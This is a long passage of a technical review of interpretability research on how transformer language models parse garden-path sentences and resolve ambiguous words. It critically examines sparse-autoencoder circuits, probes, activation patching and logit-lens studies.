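*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) compares the internal features that drive the output of Google's open model Gemma-2-2b when it predicts the next word of an unfinished garden-path sentence and when it answers a yes-or-no question about a finished one. The two sets of features had almost no overlap. This supports the idea that a model's parse and its answer can come from different mechanisms, but how strongly depends on how Hanna and Mueller found the features.

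They also studied Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters. Researchers had already published sparse autoencoders for both models. Most of the detailed work on parsing uses Pythia because it is easier to examine by hand. But Pythia can't answer the questions, so all the evidence about answers comes from Gemma.

### Measuring the preferred reading

The study uses 24 sentences of each of the three standard types (NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR), cut off just before the disambiguating word. "After the politician signed the bill" might continue with a comma, in which case the politician signed the bill. It might also continue with "was", in which case the bill is the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller measure the preference as

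$$m = p(\text{GP}) - p(\text{non-GP})$$

Here $p(\text{GP})$ is the probability of a token that fits the garden-path reading, and $p(\text{non-GP})$ is the probability of "was". The garden-path token is a comma for NP/Z sentences and a full stop for the other two types. A positive $m$ means that the model favours the garden-path reading, which "was" would rule out.

To check the measure, they changed the verb. "Rejected" needs an object and "arrived" can't have one, so each allows only one reading. The probabilities moved in the expected direction in both cases, although in Pythia "arrived" only reduced the preference for the comma to about zero, possibly because "After the politician arrived the bill" looks odd without a comma.

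Both models favoured the garden-path reading of the ambiguous NP/Z sentences but the correct reading of the NP/S sentences, giving "was" a higher probability than a full stop after "The guitarist knew the song". Hanna and Mueller left MV/RR sentences out of most of the later analysis because Pythia gave neither token much probability.

### How features get their scores

For a vector $x$ from one part of the model, a sparse autoencoder computes

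$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first step produces a list $f$ with one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's number. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and active features, so nearly all the numbers are zero for any given word. Each Pythia autoencoder has 32,768 features, and each Gemma autoencoder has 16,384.

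A feature matters for the preferred reading if setting it to zero changes $m$ a lot. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimate the effect from the feature's activation $a$ and the slope of $m$:

$$\text{effect} \approx a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

If an object detector has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the comma's lead over "was", switching the detector off should reduce that lead by about 0.2. The true relationship isn't linear, so the estimate uses the average slope over several points between zero and the actual activation.

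By this formula, a feature that favours the comma should have a positive score, but the signs in the study are reversed. Hanna and Mueller's illustration for "After the woman moved the mail" shows a score of 0.52 for a subject detector, which favours "was", and −0.39 for an object detector. These signs make sense if the score is the change in $m$ when the feature is removed.

Hanna and Mueller kept the features with effects above 0.1 in Pythia and 0.12 in Gemma. A circuit is such a set of features and the connections between them. The Pythia circuits had 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S, and the Gemma circuits had 182 for NP/Z and 179 for NP/S. They labelled the features by hand from the texts that activated them most, because language models were poor at labelling grammatical features.

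Most features in the lower layers detect a particular word. One responds only to "the", which doesn't favor either reading, but the feature still affected the preference. The upper layers contain more grammatical information. In Pythia, one feature responds to places where a subordinate clause could end. In the politician sentence, that place is "bill" on the garden-path reading and "signed" on the other. Another feature responds to the subjects of embedded clauses, like "the song" in "The guitarist knew the song was too long", and a third responds mostly to objects and nouns in prepositional phrases. Some features had no clear interpretation.

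### Switching subject and object detectors

To test their labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the features while Pythia processed the text. At "bill", they set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to zero. They also turned the clause-end detectors on at "signed" and off at "bill". These settings match the reading in which the politician signed something unspecified and "the bill" starts a new clause.

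Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The reverse intervention on NP/S sentences made Pythia prefer the full stop. Both results held on nearly 8,000 sentences per construction, even though the features came from only 24.

In Gemma, where activations are generally much larger, setting the chosen detectors to 100 reversed the preference on NP/Z sentences. The NP/S result is less convincing. The probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to one in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but more than 99 per cent of the probability was on other tokens. The intervention clearly suppressed the correct reading, but the evidence that it produced the garden-path one is much weaker.

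### One parse or several

A model that represents both readings of an ambiguous sentence has a second one available when the question arrives. To test whether Pythia does this, Hanna and Mueller measured the features for each reading in its upper layers on the ambiguous sentences. Both groups of features had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of the features in each group were active. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both readings.

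This test was almost certain to pass, because a feature that is never active has an estimated effect of zero and would never have entered the circuit. The original search gave a more informative result, which is that it found influential features for both readings. The percentages add a little, because if more than half of each group is active on average, at least some sentences must activate features from both.

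The second test used probes that take the vectors of two words and give probabilities for the grammatical relation between them. "The bill" is the object of "signed" on the garden-path reading but has no direct relation to it on the other. The probes mostly favoured the object relation for NP/Z and no relation for NP/S, in line with the next-word probabilities. They gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where the probes worked badly.

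The probes and the next-word predictions also seem to rely on some of the same information. In layers 3 and 4, about 35 to 45 per cent of the circuit's features were among those with the most influence on the probes, compared with almost none expected by chance. But the probes usually gave both readings some probability even when the verb allowed only one, so the probability of the second reading may come partly from the probe's errors and is weak evidence that the model was keeping that reading open.

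Hanna and Mueller adapted these probes from *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022), which studied two sizes of GPT-2. The probes imitate a parser that keeps a stack of partly built trees. At each step, the parser either links the top two trees, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. The probes can therefore describe an unfinished sentence, whereas the distance-based probe that Li and colleagues used always produces a complete tree.

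In this kind of parser, however, the label "no relation" means only that the next step is to read another word. The parser might do that on the garden-path reading too, since "the bill" could continue as "the bill on fishing rights" and the parser would have to finish that phrase before attaching it to the verb.

Eisape and colleagues compared three probe designs: one based on distances between vectors, a small neural network applied to the top two items on the stack, and one with no explicit stack. The small network recovered trees most accurately. They tested the probes on sentence openings like "Even though the band left the party", which can continue with "went on". The surprisal of "went on" was higher with "left", which can take "the party" as its object, than with "performed". With "left", the probe also gave less probability to the parse that fits this ending.

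They then edited GPT-2's vectors in small steps that raised the probe's probability for a chosen parse:

$$\hat{h} = h + \epsilon \nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(\text{parse step} \mid h)$$

With the small-network probe, this changed the next-word predictions as expected. The largest effect was in layer 2 of the smaller GPT-2, where endings like "went on" became about eight times as probable. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but an eightfold increase is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be about twentyfold.) The other two designs didn't steer the model as expected. Even with the best design, the effects on endings that fit both parses or neither were hard to interpret, and Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms. Hanna and Mueller object that the probe assumes a mechanism the model probably doesn't use, although they adopt the design for their own check.

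If models keep several parses open, they might keep more of them than people do. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tests whether this could explain why surprisal predicts much shorter reading delays than people show. For one garden-path construction, GPT-2 shows four extra bits of surprisal, which predict a delay of about 8 milliseconds, but people slow down by more than 300 milliseconds.

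Since researchers can't directly set the number of parses in a model like GPT-2, the study uses recurrent neural network grammars. These models predict a sentence's structure along with its words, and a search algorithm keeps the $k$ most probable parses. The probability of the next word is then an average over those parses:

$$P(w) = \sum_{s} P(w \mid s)P(s)$$

Suppose the object parse has a probability of 0.9 and gives "was" a probability of 0.001, while the correct parse has a probability of 0.1 and gives "was" a probability of 0.2. The total probability of "was" is then about 0.021. If the search drops the correct parse, that probability falls to 0.001, which adds over 4 bits of surprisal.

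The study varied $k$, the number of parses the models kept, from 1 to 1,000. Garden-path effects were largest when $k$ was between 2 and 10. With $k = 1$, the parses were so poor that even the clear sentences had high surprisal. But the predicted delays were far too small at every setting, even when the models could use only parses that fit the wrong reading, so keeping fewer parses open can't explain the human delays. The study doesn't count the parses in transformers, and it describes the number as poorly understood in both people and language models.

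Two details of the study bear on Hanna and Mueller's evidence. Even with 1,000 parses, the search often kept none that fit the correct reading, because many differed only in irrelevant details. Having several parses therefore doesn't mean having both readings. The disambiguating word also had too much probability under the wrong reading, where it is ungrammatical. If transformers behave similarly, some of the probability of "was" may come from the garden-path reading, and $m$ doesn't separate the two readings cleanly.

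### The features behind the answers

For the second task, Hanna and Mueller wrote two questions about each complete sentence, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". For example, "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that the boy who was given the chicken smiled, so the answer to "Did the boy smile?" is "yes" and the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is "no". Pythia scored 50 per cent because it always gave the same answer, which is correct for half of the questions.

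Gemma correctly answered 40 of the 48 NP/S questions (83.3 per cent) and 34 of the 48 NP/Z questions (70.9 per cent). It had scored 70.7 and 90 per cent on two ordinary question-answering tests, so it could handle the format.

We can't tell from the averages how often Gemma answered from the garden-path reading. It could have gotten all 24 of the NP/Z questions with the answer "yes" right but only 10 of the 24 with the answer "no", or, if its errors were spread evenly, 17 of each. Only wrong answers to the "no" questions would resemble the lingering misreadings that Christianson and colleagues found in people.

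Hanna and Mueller next searched for the features behind these answers. They used the same method, but with $p(\text{Yes}) - p(\text{No})$ as the measure and a lower threshold of 0.05. They then measured the resulting circuit's overlap with the parsing circuit by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two circuits combined. The overlap was 0 per cent for NP/S and 0.2 per cent for NP/Z.

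They also changed the parsing features while Gemma answered the questions. Turning subject detectors up and object detectors off, or the reverse, made little difference to accuracy. In a further test, they switched off the ten features that most favoured the garden-path reading or the ten that most favoured the correct one. The table shows the share of correct answers that Hanna and Mueller report for each case:

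| Features switched off in Gemma-2-2b | NP/S questions | NP/Z questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| NP/S features for the garden path | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| NP/S features for the correct reading | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| NP/Z features for the garden path | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| NP/Z features for the correct reading | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| MV/RR features for the garden path | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| MV/RR features for the correct reading | 83.3% | 60.4% |

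When the features came from the same construction as the questions, the score never changed by more than one question. The only large changes are in the last two rows, on NP/Z questions. Removing support for the garden path raised the score and removing support for the correct reading lowered it, as one would expect if parsing features influenced the answers. But these changes are weak evidence, because the features came from a different construction, the changes amount to four and five questions, and the study's text describes the second change, a decrease, as an increase.

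The features that most influenced the answer were largely unrelated to either parse. Many directly promoted "Yes" or "No", and the "Yes" features were often active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller therefore reject two explanations borrowed from research on human readers. In their terms, a model repairs its parse by reusing the earlier subject and object features, and reanalyses the sentence by building a new structure from the words. They found little reuse of the earlier features and no influential new syntactic ones, though they don't rule out that some exist.

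A feature that promotes "Yes" could reflect response bias, but it could also be the last step of a careful reading of the sentence, since any model that answers "Yes" needs some internal state that makes the word probable. The feature would indicate bias if it were active whatever the question. Gemma scored well above 50 per cent, so it must have distinguished between the questions somehow, but the labels of the top features don't show how.

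### Testing the inference

In Gemma, changing the parsing features had a large effect on continuations, most clearly for NP/Z sentences, but little effect on answers, as one would expect if the two relied on separate components. This is good evidence that the main parsing features have little influence on the answers, but it doesn't show how often a parse and an answer disagree.

Hanna and Mueller measure Gemma's preference after "After the politician signed the bill", before any word rules out the garden-path reading, but they measure its answer after the whole sentence. If Gemma first prefers the comma and later correctly answers that the politician didn't sign the bill, its preference and answer fit different readings because it has used the new evidence in the rest of the sentence. Like Li and colleagues, Hanna and Mueller don't compare the two measures sentence by sentence, so their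 study doesn't show how often they differ.

Gemma's accuracy was also higher on NP/S, where its first preference was correct, than on NP/Z, where that preference was wrong. This would be consistent with the initial parse influencing the answers, but the difference is only six questions, and the NP/S questions may just have been easier.

The circuits themselves are incomplete. Researchers check a circuit $C$ by switching off all the features outside it and comparing the result with that of the full model $M$. The measure is called faithfulness:

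$$F = \text{average of } \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every feature off, and $m$ is now a difference in logits. A perfect circuit scores 1. Pythia's circuits scored 0.20 for NP/S and 3.48 for NP/Z, so the NP/S circuit reproduced a fifth of the preference and the NP/Z circuit more than tripled it. Gemma's circuits, the ones that matter for the answers, scored only 0.07 and 0.23. Hanna and Mueller got these scores even though they left on all the features in the first layers, including those outside the circuit. To get close to 1, they needed many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

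Low faithfulness is a serious problem for the claim that the two tasks share almost nothing, because two short lists of the strongest features can have no overlap even if many weaker features contribute to both tasks. It does less damage to the claim that the parsing features matter, which the interventions support separately.

The figure of 0 per cent is also suspicious because the two circuits should share at least some word detectors, since Gemma has to use the words of the sentence to answer correctly. Hanna and Mueller explain elsewhere that their method often misses detectors for words that occur in only one example. The lists therefore omit features that both tasks almost certainly need, and could also omit shared grammatical features.

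Scoring features by $p(\text{Yes}) - p(\text{No})$ could also miss features that represent the parse. A feature for the correct reading of the boy and the chicken should push towards "Yes" when the question is whether the boy smiled, and towards "No" when it is whether he fed the chicken. These effects would partly cancel out in an average over both questions, while a feature that always promotes "Yes" would keep its full score. The accuracy tests don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of separation than the overlap figures.

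More recent work casts doubt on whether sparse autoencoders are suited to this comparison. In *Priors in Time*, which Mueller co-wrote, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that these autoencoders treat the vectors at different words as independent. But in the two models they measured, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variation in a vector. The vectors also become more complex as a text goes on, while a standard autoencoder assumes that about the same number of features is enough throughout.

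Lubana and colleagues prove that when an autoencoder allows too few active features for this complexity, even very similar vectors can activate different features. The same information about a parse could therefore activate one feature in a short fragment and another in a complete sentence followed by a question. Anyone counting shared features would then treat these as two separate mechanisms.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. They report that the predictable part correctly parses garden-path sentences, where existing autoencoders do poorly. This is the closest follow-up to Hanna and Mueller's study, but it tests a new tool and doesn't repeat their comparison between parsing and answering. The evidence for that comparison still comes from one model of about 2 billion parameters, without instruction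 tuning, and there is no well-known replication in a larger one. A replication could avoid the feature-matching problem by replacing whole vectors, as Ding did for continuations, and measuring the answers.

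## Ambiguous words and the order of processing across layers

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) replaced whole vectors inside Gemma 2 models and measured the effect on the answers. This kind of experiment is missing for garden-path sentences. They mainly used ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "seal", in contexts that make the intended sense clear.

Lepori and colleagues began with a conversation from September 2024 with Gemini, Google's commercial model. The user's first message implied that a bank was the side of a river, and Gemini's reply treated it as one. The next message asked about the same bank, and Gemini answered as if it were a financial institution. They also give a shorter example, in which John walks to the bank to fish and the question is whether he can use an ATM there. A model that answers "yes" has misread "bank" as a financial institution.

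The conversation by itself shows only that two replies conflict. It includes no internal measure, so the rest of the study uses open models.

### The race-condition hypothesis

In computing, a race condition arises when a system runs two processes in parallel but depends on them finishing in a particular order. Lepori and colleagues propose that transformers have this problem. One process moves information from the context ("fishing") into the vector at "bank". Another moves information from "bank" into the vectors of the question, where the model forms its answer. Both happen in the same layers, so a question token at layer 15 can read only the layer-15 vector for "bank".

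Suppose the question tokens copy information from "bank" mostly in layers 10 to 20. If the context has settled "bank" on the river sense by layer 8, the answer will be right. If irrelevant text delays this until layer 25, the question tokens will already have copied a vector that still favours the financial sense. The vector at "bank" then ends up with the river sense, while the answer fits the financial one.

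The hypothesis is that the question tokens take in information about the ambiguous word during a critical window of layers, and that changes to the word's vector after that don't affect the answer. It also claims that wrong answers come from words whose sense is still unsettled during the window. But the question tokens can also get information from "fishing" without going through "bank", so a good test has to separate these two routes.

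### Paired questions and distractors

For each of the test's 20 ambiguous words, Lepori and colleagues wrote two cue sentences, such as "I am holding a fishing rod" and "I am trying to make a deposit" for "bank". Each prompt contained a cue sentence, then a sentence with the ambiguous word ("I see a bank"), then either "Is it a geographical feature?" or "Is it a financial institution?"

A model scored a point only if it answered both questions correctly. Random guessing therefore gives 25 per cent, and a model that always says "yes" gets zero. This scoring controls for the response bias that made several of the garden-path results hard to interpret.

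To make the task harder, the researchers placed up to five random Wikipedia sentences around the cue as distractors. In one example, "I am at the zoo" is followed by a sentence about a basketball semi-final and then "I see a seal. Is it an emblem?" They drew the distractors three times, which gave 120 question pairs for each combination of distractor count and cue position.

The main model was gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. It did about as well as possible without distractors, but its accuracy fell sharply with them, even though the longest prompts had only 100 to 200 tokens. For the internal analysis of ambiguous words, Lepori and colleagues chose a condition with three distractors in which the model got exactly 50 per cent of the pairs right, which left room for an intervention to raise or lower the score.

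They ran the same tests on two other sets of prompts. One set told the model that a country had renamed its capital ("from Cairo to Beirut"), and the other gave the gender of someone in a stereotyped profession. Neither set contains ambiguous words, but both require the context to override a strong association.

### When the question stops reading

Attention from later tokens to the ambiguous word was highest in the middle layers. This fits the idea of a critical window, but attention weights show only where a model could be copying information, and that information may not affect the answer.

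Lepori and colleagues next applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt and compared the logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer. The raw results were misleading because "no" tended to have the higher logit in the first half of the layers and "yes" in the second half, whichever answer was correct. At layer 10, for instance, "no" might have the higher logit for both the question about a geographical feature and the one about a financial institution, which fits neither reading.

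To remove this bias, they compared questions that the model eventually got right with those it got wrong:

$$d_l = \text{mean}_{\text{right}}(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}) - \text{mean}_{\text{wrong}}(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$$

Here $z$ is a logit at layer $l$, and $d_l$ was calculated separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". Suppose the average lead of "yes" at layer 25 is 4 when the model will correctly answer "yes" and 1.5 when it will wrongly answer "no". The lens gives "yes" the higher logit in both cases, but the difference of 2.5 still contains information about the final answer.

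On average, this difference was near zero in the early layers and became clear around layer 20, about halfway through the model. But Lepori and colleagues say that for a single question, one couldn't necessarily read off the answer until the last several layers.

Their causal test blocked attention to either the cue or the distractors in five layers at a time. In early layers, blocking the cue lowered accuracy and blocking the distractors raised it. From about the middle of the model onwards, neither had much effect. This is good evidence that the model has to use the context by a certain depth. But it doesn't show that the information passes through "bank", because the test blocked attention to the cue from the question tokens as well as from that word.

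In the smaller gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, the window ended around layer 10. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the window may grow with the number of layers, which could partly explain why deeper models make better use of context. Two models from one family are weak evidence for that.

### Replacing the vector at the word

To examine the word itself, the researchers used a method called a patchscope. They copied the word's vector from various layers into a separate prompt, "Tell me about X X X", and had the model describe what the word referred to. For "spring" in a context about water, the model described the Spring Framework, a software tool, when given the vector from layer 0, the season when given the one from layer 6, and a natural source of water when given the one from layer 8. For "bow", the description changed from a weapon at layer 6 to a decorative knot at layer 8.

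A second language model judged which sense each description fitted. Distractors delayed the correct sense. The correct sense also appeared less often overall in the question pairs that the model got wrong, and in some of these it never appeared. A delay can't explain those last failures, where the answer may simply agree with the word's vector. The scoring was generous, because one correct description at any layer counted for all later layers.

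The next experiment, cross-patching, took the word's vector from a prompt without distractors and put it into the same layer of the prompt with distractors. Accuracy rose in all three sets of prompts. Changing the vector at the word was therefore enough to change the answer, which the blocked-attention test couldn't show.

Backpatching tests the timing by taking the word's vector from a later layer and inserting it at an earlier layer of the same prompt, so that the question tokens can use it in time. This adds no new context, so if the answer becomes correct, the model had already computed something useful at the word, but too late. For ambiguous words, backpatching improved accuracy by more than 30 per cent.

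The inserted vector passes through some layers a second time, so the extra processing might explain the gain. Lepori and colleagues tested a frozen version that held the vector fixed at every layer between the target and the source. The results were mostly similar, so timing seems to explain most of the effect, although the frozen version did worse when they inserted the vector at layer 2 or 4.

The 30 per cent figure is a best case, though, because the researchers searched over combinations of source and target layers for each question pair and counted a success if any of them worked. No single combination produced such a gain, and putting vectors from late layers into the earliest ones often reduced accuracy. A control that added random noise, with roughly 200 attempts per pair, helped only a little. But the noise was 1 or 5 per cent of the size of the values, probably a much smaller change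 than swapping in a vector from another layer. The scoring is a better safeguard, because one patch had to make both answers correct, which it couldn't do by making "yes" more likely in general.

These results differ from those for garden-path sentences, where changing the main parsing features in Gemma-2-2b had little effect on its answers. The difference may arise because word senses influence answers more than parses do, or because replacing a whole vector captures information that a few features leave out.

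Lepori and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the blocked-attention and patching experiments in Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023. They propose adding recurrent connections to new models, which would let the late vectors of earlier words influence the early layers of later words. For existing models, they propose having a program do the backpatching during use. This isn't practical yet, because someone would have to know in advance which word to patch and which layers to use.

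Writing out intermediate reasoning might also help. If a model writes "this is a river bank" before it answers, the output of its late layers goes back to the first layer as ordinary text. The experiments with ambiguous words required short answers, so they don't test this. The Gemini conversation suggests that writing out reasoning wouldn't always work, since Gemini's first reply was already in the context when Gemini made the mistake.

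In image generators, the internal reading and the output can be wrong together. These systems first encode the prompt and then draw from the encoding. In *Follow the Flow* (2025), one generator drew a zebra crossing when given the prompt "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station". The study collected 110 failures of this type in which the prompt made the intended sense clear. In 93 per cent of them, the encoding of the ambiguous item already had the wrong sense, so the picture matched the internal reading.

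### How context reaches the word

The outcome depends on how quickly information from the cue reaches the ambiguous word. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. An attention head is one of several units in an attention block, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. They used sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb" in two small Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

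They measured success by how well the distance between the two vectors for "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The distance explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings for the smaller model and 52 per cent for the larger one.

In Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 gave an average attention weight of 0.76 to the word that disambiguates the noun, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". This head may just attend to the previous word rather than resolve word senses. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of". A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly", but it didn't reliably attend to the cue when the cue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat". Pythia-410M had several heads that kept attending to the cue in all of these conditions.

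Rivière and Trott then disabled the parts of these heads that determine where they attend. In Pythia-14M, this removed about a fifth more of the model's score than disabling other heads in the same layer. In Pythia-410M, the average effect was tiny, and there was no effect in the layer that best matched human ratings. The larger model probably has other heads that can do the same job, so it is hardest to demonstrate the individual importance of the heads with the most convincing attention patterns.

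Most of the relevant heads in Pythia-410M were in layers 1 to 4 of 24, so information from a nearby cue could reach the ambiguous word well before the middle of the model. Rivière and Trott didn't put whole sentences between the cue and the word, so their results don't show whether distractors stop these heads from picking up the cue, as the race-condition hypothesis would suggest.

After the information arrives, the vectors for the two senses move apart and then partly back together. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared vectors for the same word in different senses, such as the animal "bear" and the verb in "couldn't bear the weight". They used GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, and measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when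 they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. The other two models showed the same rise and fall. However, the next-word predictions for the two senses kept moving apart until the end.

Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers keep the distinction in a form that the angle between vectors doesn't capture well. They support this with a patching experiment in which they swapped a late-layer vector between two sentences. About 95 per cent of the top ten predicted words then matched those of the sentence the vector came from.

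The patching result is less impressive than it looks. When a model receives the other sentence's vector with only a few layers left, those layers can do little to change the resulting prediction. The study also selected pairs whose final predictions differed, so some divergence at the end was inevitable. One printed example can't work in these causal models because "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" have the same words before "bank", which makes the vectors for "bank" identical.

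The rise and fall in distance doesn't depend on the patching, and it affects any attempt to measure a preferred reading by similarity. A late-layer vector for "bank" might be about equally close to typical examples of both senses even though the model's predictions clearly favour one. Scott and colleagues offer this as an explanation for an earlier result by Capone and colleagues, who had instruction-tuned models rate how similar two uses of a word were. The models' ratings matched human ratings moderately well but correlated only weakly with the distances between the models' own vectors.

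A sense may not correspond to a single internal feature. *ICA Lens* (2026) separates the vectors for "bank" in GPT-2 Small into components. Every occurrence of the word starts with the same vector, and later layers add components related to finance, companies and investment. The study warns against reading certain components for the river sense as a single river-bank feature, because they reflect the wider scene.

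### Competing answers in the middle layers

The race-condition hypothesis is about a correct sense that appears too late in processing. Middle layers might also favour a wrong answer that the final layer no longer favours. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested this second possibility in 18 base language models, which had no instruction tuning. The models came from six families and had 124 million to 405 billion parameters.

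Most of the study's prompts are not ambiguous. "The capital of Illinois is" has one meaning, and "Chicago" is a tempting wrong answer rather than a second reading. The study can therefore show whether a model's answer changes from layer to layer, but it offers only indirect evidence about ambiguous sentences.

At each layer, Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to calculate the log-odds of the correct answer over its competitor:

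$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{competitor})$$

A negative value means that the layer favours the competitor. Let $m$ be the lowest value in any layer and $L$ the number of layers. The change-of-mind measure is

$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \geq 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

Time to decision is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead or level through the last layer. If there is no such layer, it is set to $L$. The paper's formula takes the maximum of the layers that meet this condition, but that would always give the last layer, so "maximum" must be a typo for "minimum".

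Suppose a model has five layers with log-odds of −0.5, −2.0, −1.0, 0.5 and 1.5. The lowest value is −2.0, at layer 2, where the competitor is about 7.4 times as probable as the correct answer. The final value is positive, so $\min(0, 1.5)$ is 0 and the change of mind is $0 - (-2.0) = 2.0$. The correct answer is ahead from layer 4 onwards, so the time to decision is 4.

The name "change of mind" is a little misleading. A model whose log-odds go from −3 to −1 also scores 2.0, although it favours the wrong answer throughout. A model whose log-odds go from 1.5 to −0.5 scores zero, although it switched from the correct answer to the wrong one. Such reversals can happen. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses the logit lens to find where later layers suppress the correct answer.

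Hu and colleagues compared items that had a tempting competitor with items that didn't, such as "The capital of France is", where few people would think of Marseilles. The table gives their results for the five text tasks:

| Task | Correct answer and competitor | Items with / without a tempting competitor | Larger change of mind with a competitor? | Later decision with a competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
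| Recalling a capital | Springfield, Chicago | 42 / 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing between two named cities | Springfield, Chicago | 42 / 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Classifying an animal (whale) | mammal, fish | 6 / 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Gender of a carpenter who is a grandmother | woman, man | 40 / 40 | No | Yes |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | valid, invalid (or the reverse) | 48 / 144 | No | Yes |

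The change-of-mind effect appeared in factual tasks but not in the two that depend on reasoning from the prompt. In those two, the correct answer took longer to move ahead when it had a competitor, but the competitor's lead didn't grow. One of them, the gender task, most resembles interpreting an ambiguous word because an earlier sentence has to override the model's expectation.

The results also varied with model size. When models had to recall a capital and another city was a tempting wrong answer, GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout its layers, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 switched from the wrong city to the right one, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout. Mid-size models switched most strongly overall, but they also did so on items without a tempting competitor, so some of their switching must have another cause. The largest models settled on an answer earliest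 on both kinds of item, and competitors delayed larger models less.

### Objections to the logit lens

All of these results depend on the logit lens's assumption that middle layers use the same format as the final layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, middle layers may organise information very differently.

The tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate correction for each layer:

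$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell) \qquad \text{tuned lens: } W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are learned. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the ordinary lens decoded middle layers with an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned lens. The learned lens also made one mechanism visible six layers earlier. A late time to decision could therefore mean either that the decision formed late or that the lens couldn't decode it sooner.

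The two lenses can also rank different words highest. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that common words dominate the early layers under the tuned lens, while rarer words dominate under the logit lens. The paper argues that the tuned-lens result reflects what the early layers contain.

This suggests another explanation for some of the results on capitals. "Chicago" is probably more common in training text than "Springfield", and "Paris" is certainly more common than "Marseilles". If early layers favour common words, they will favour "Chicago", which is wrong, and "Paris", which is right, even though neither preference is an answer to the question. Hu and colleagues chose many competitors because they are the largest city in the state or country, so it is difficult to separate the effect of word frequency from that of a tempting belief.

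They answer doubts about the lens by saying that they repeated the analysis with the tuned lens, for the models that had one, and found similar results. But the comparison they present is from a second experiment, which used measures from the layers to predict human accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements. The two lenses predicted the human data about equally well. That doesn't show whether the competitor also leads in the middle layers under the tuned lens.

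The human data provide some support for the measures. In many cases, adding information from the layers to the final probabilities improved predictions of human behaviour, which would be surprising if the lens produced only noise. But many combinations of model, measure and human response showed almost no relationship. A measure can also track how hard an item is without revealing which answer the model preferred at intermediate layers.

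Even a perfectly accurate lens result would be open to interpretation, because the model keeps processing after the layer being read. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the leading word at layer 10, and that the model may use information that never appears among the leading words. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, limits its analysis to the last ten layers and treats the lens as a sign of what can be decoded, without claiming that it shows causes.

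A middle-layer result can be called a preference if that only means a stated measure favours one option. We need more evidence to say that the model first preferred Chicago and then changed to Springfield, because later layers might never have used the signal for Chicago. Researchers could test this by removing that signal and checking whether the later layers behave differently, but Hu and colleagues don't. The case for the race-condition hypothesis is stronger because Lepori and colleagues changed the vectors and found that the answers changed too.

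### Switching between text and image

The logit lens has also produced evidence of repeated switching. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models an image and a text that contradicted each other. The image might show a red square while the text said the square was the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. Neither source is ambiguous, but the model has to choose between two answers, as it does between two readings of an ambiguous prompt.

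The study first measured how uncertain each model was when it had only the text or only the image. Its measure was entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. If $H_t$ is the entropy with the text and $H_v$ the entropy with the image, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

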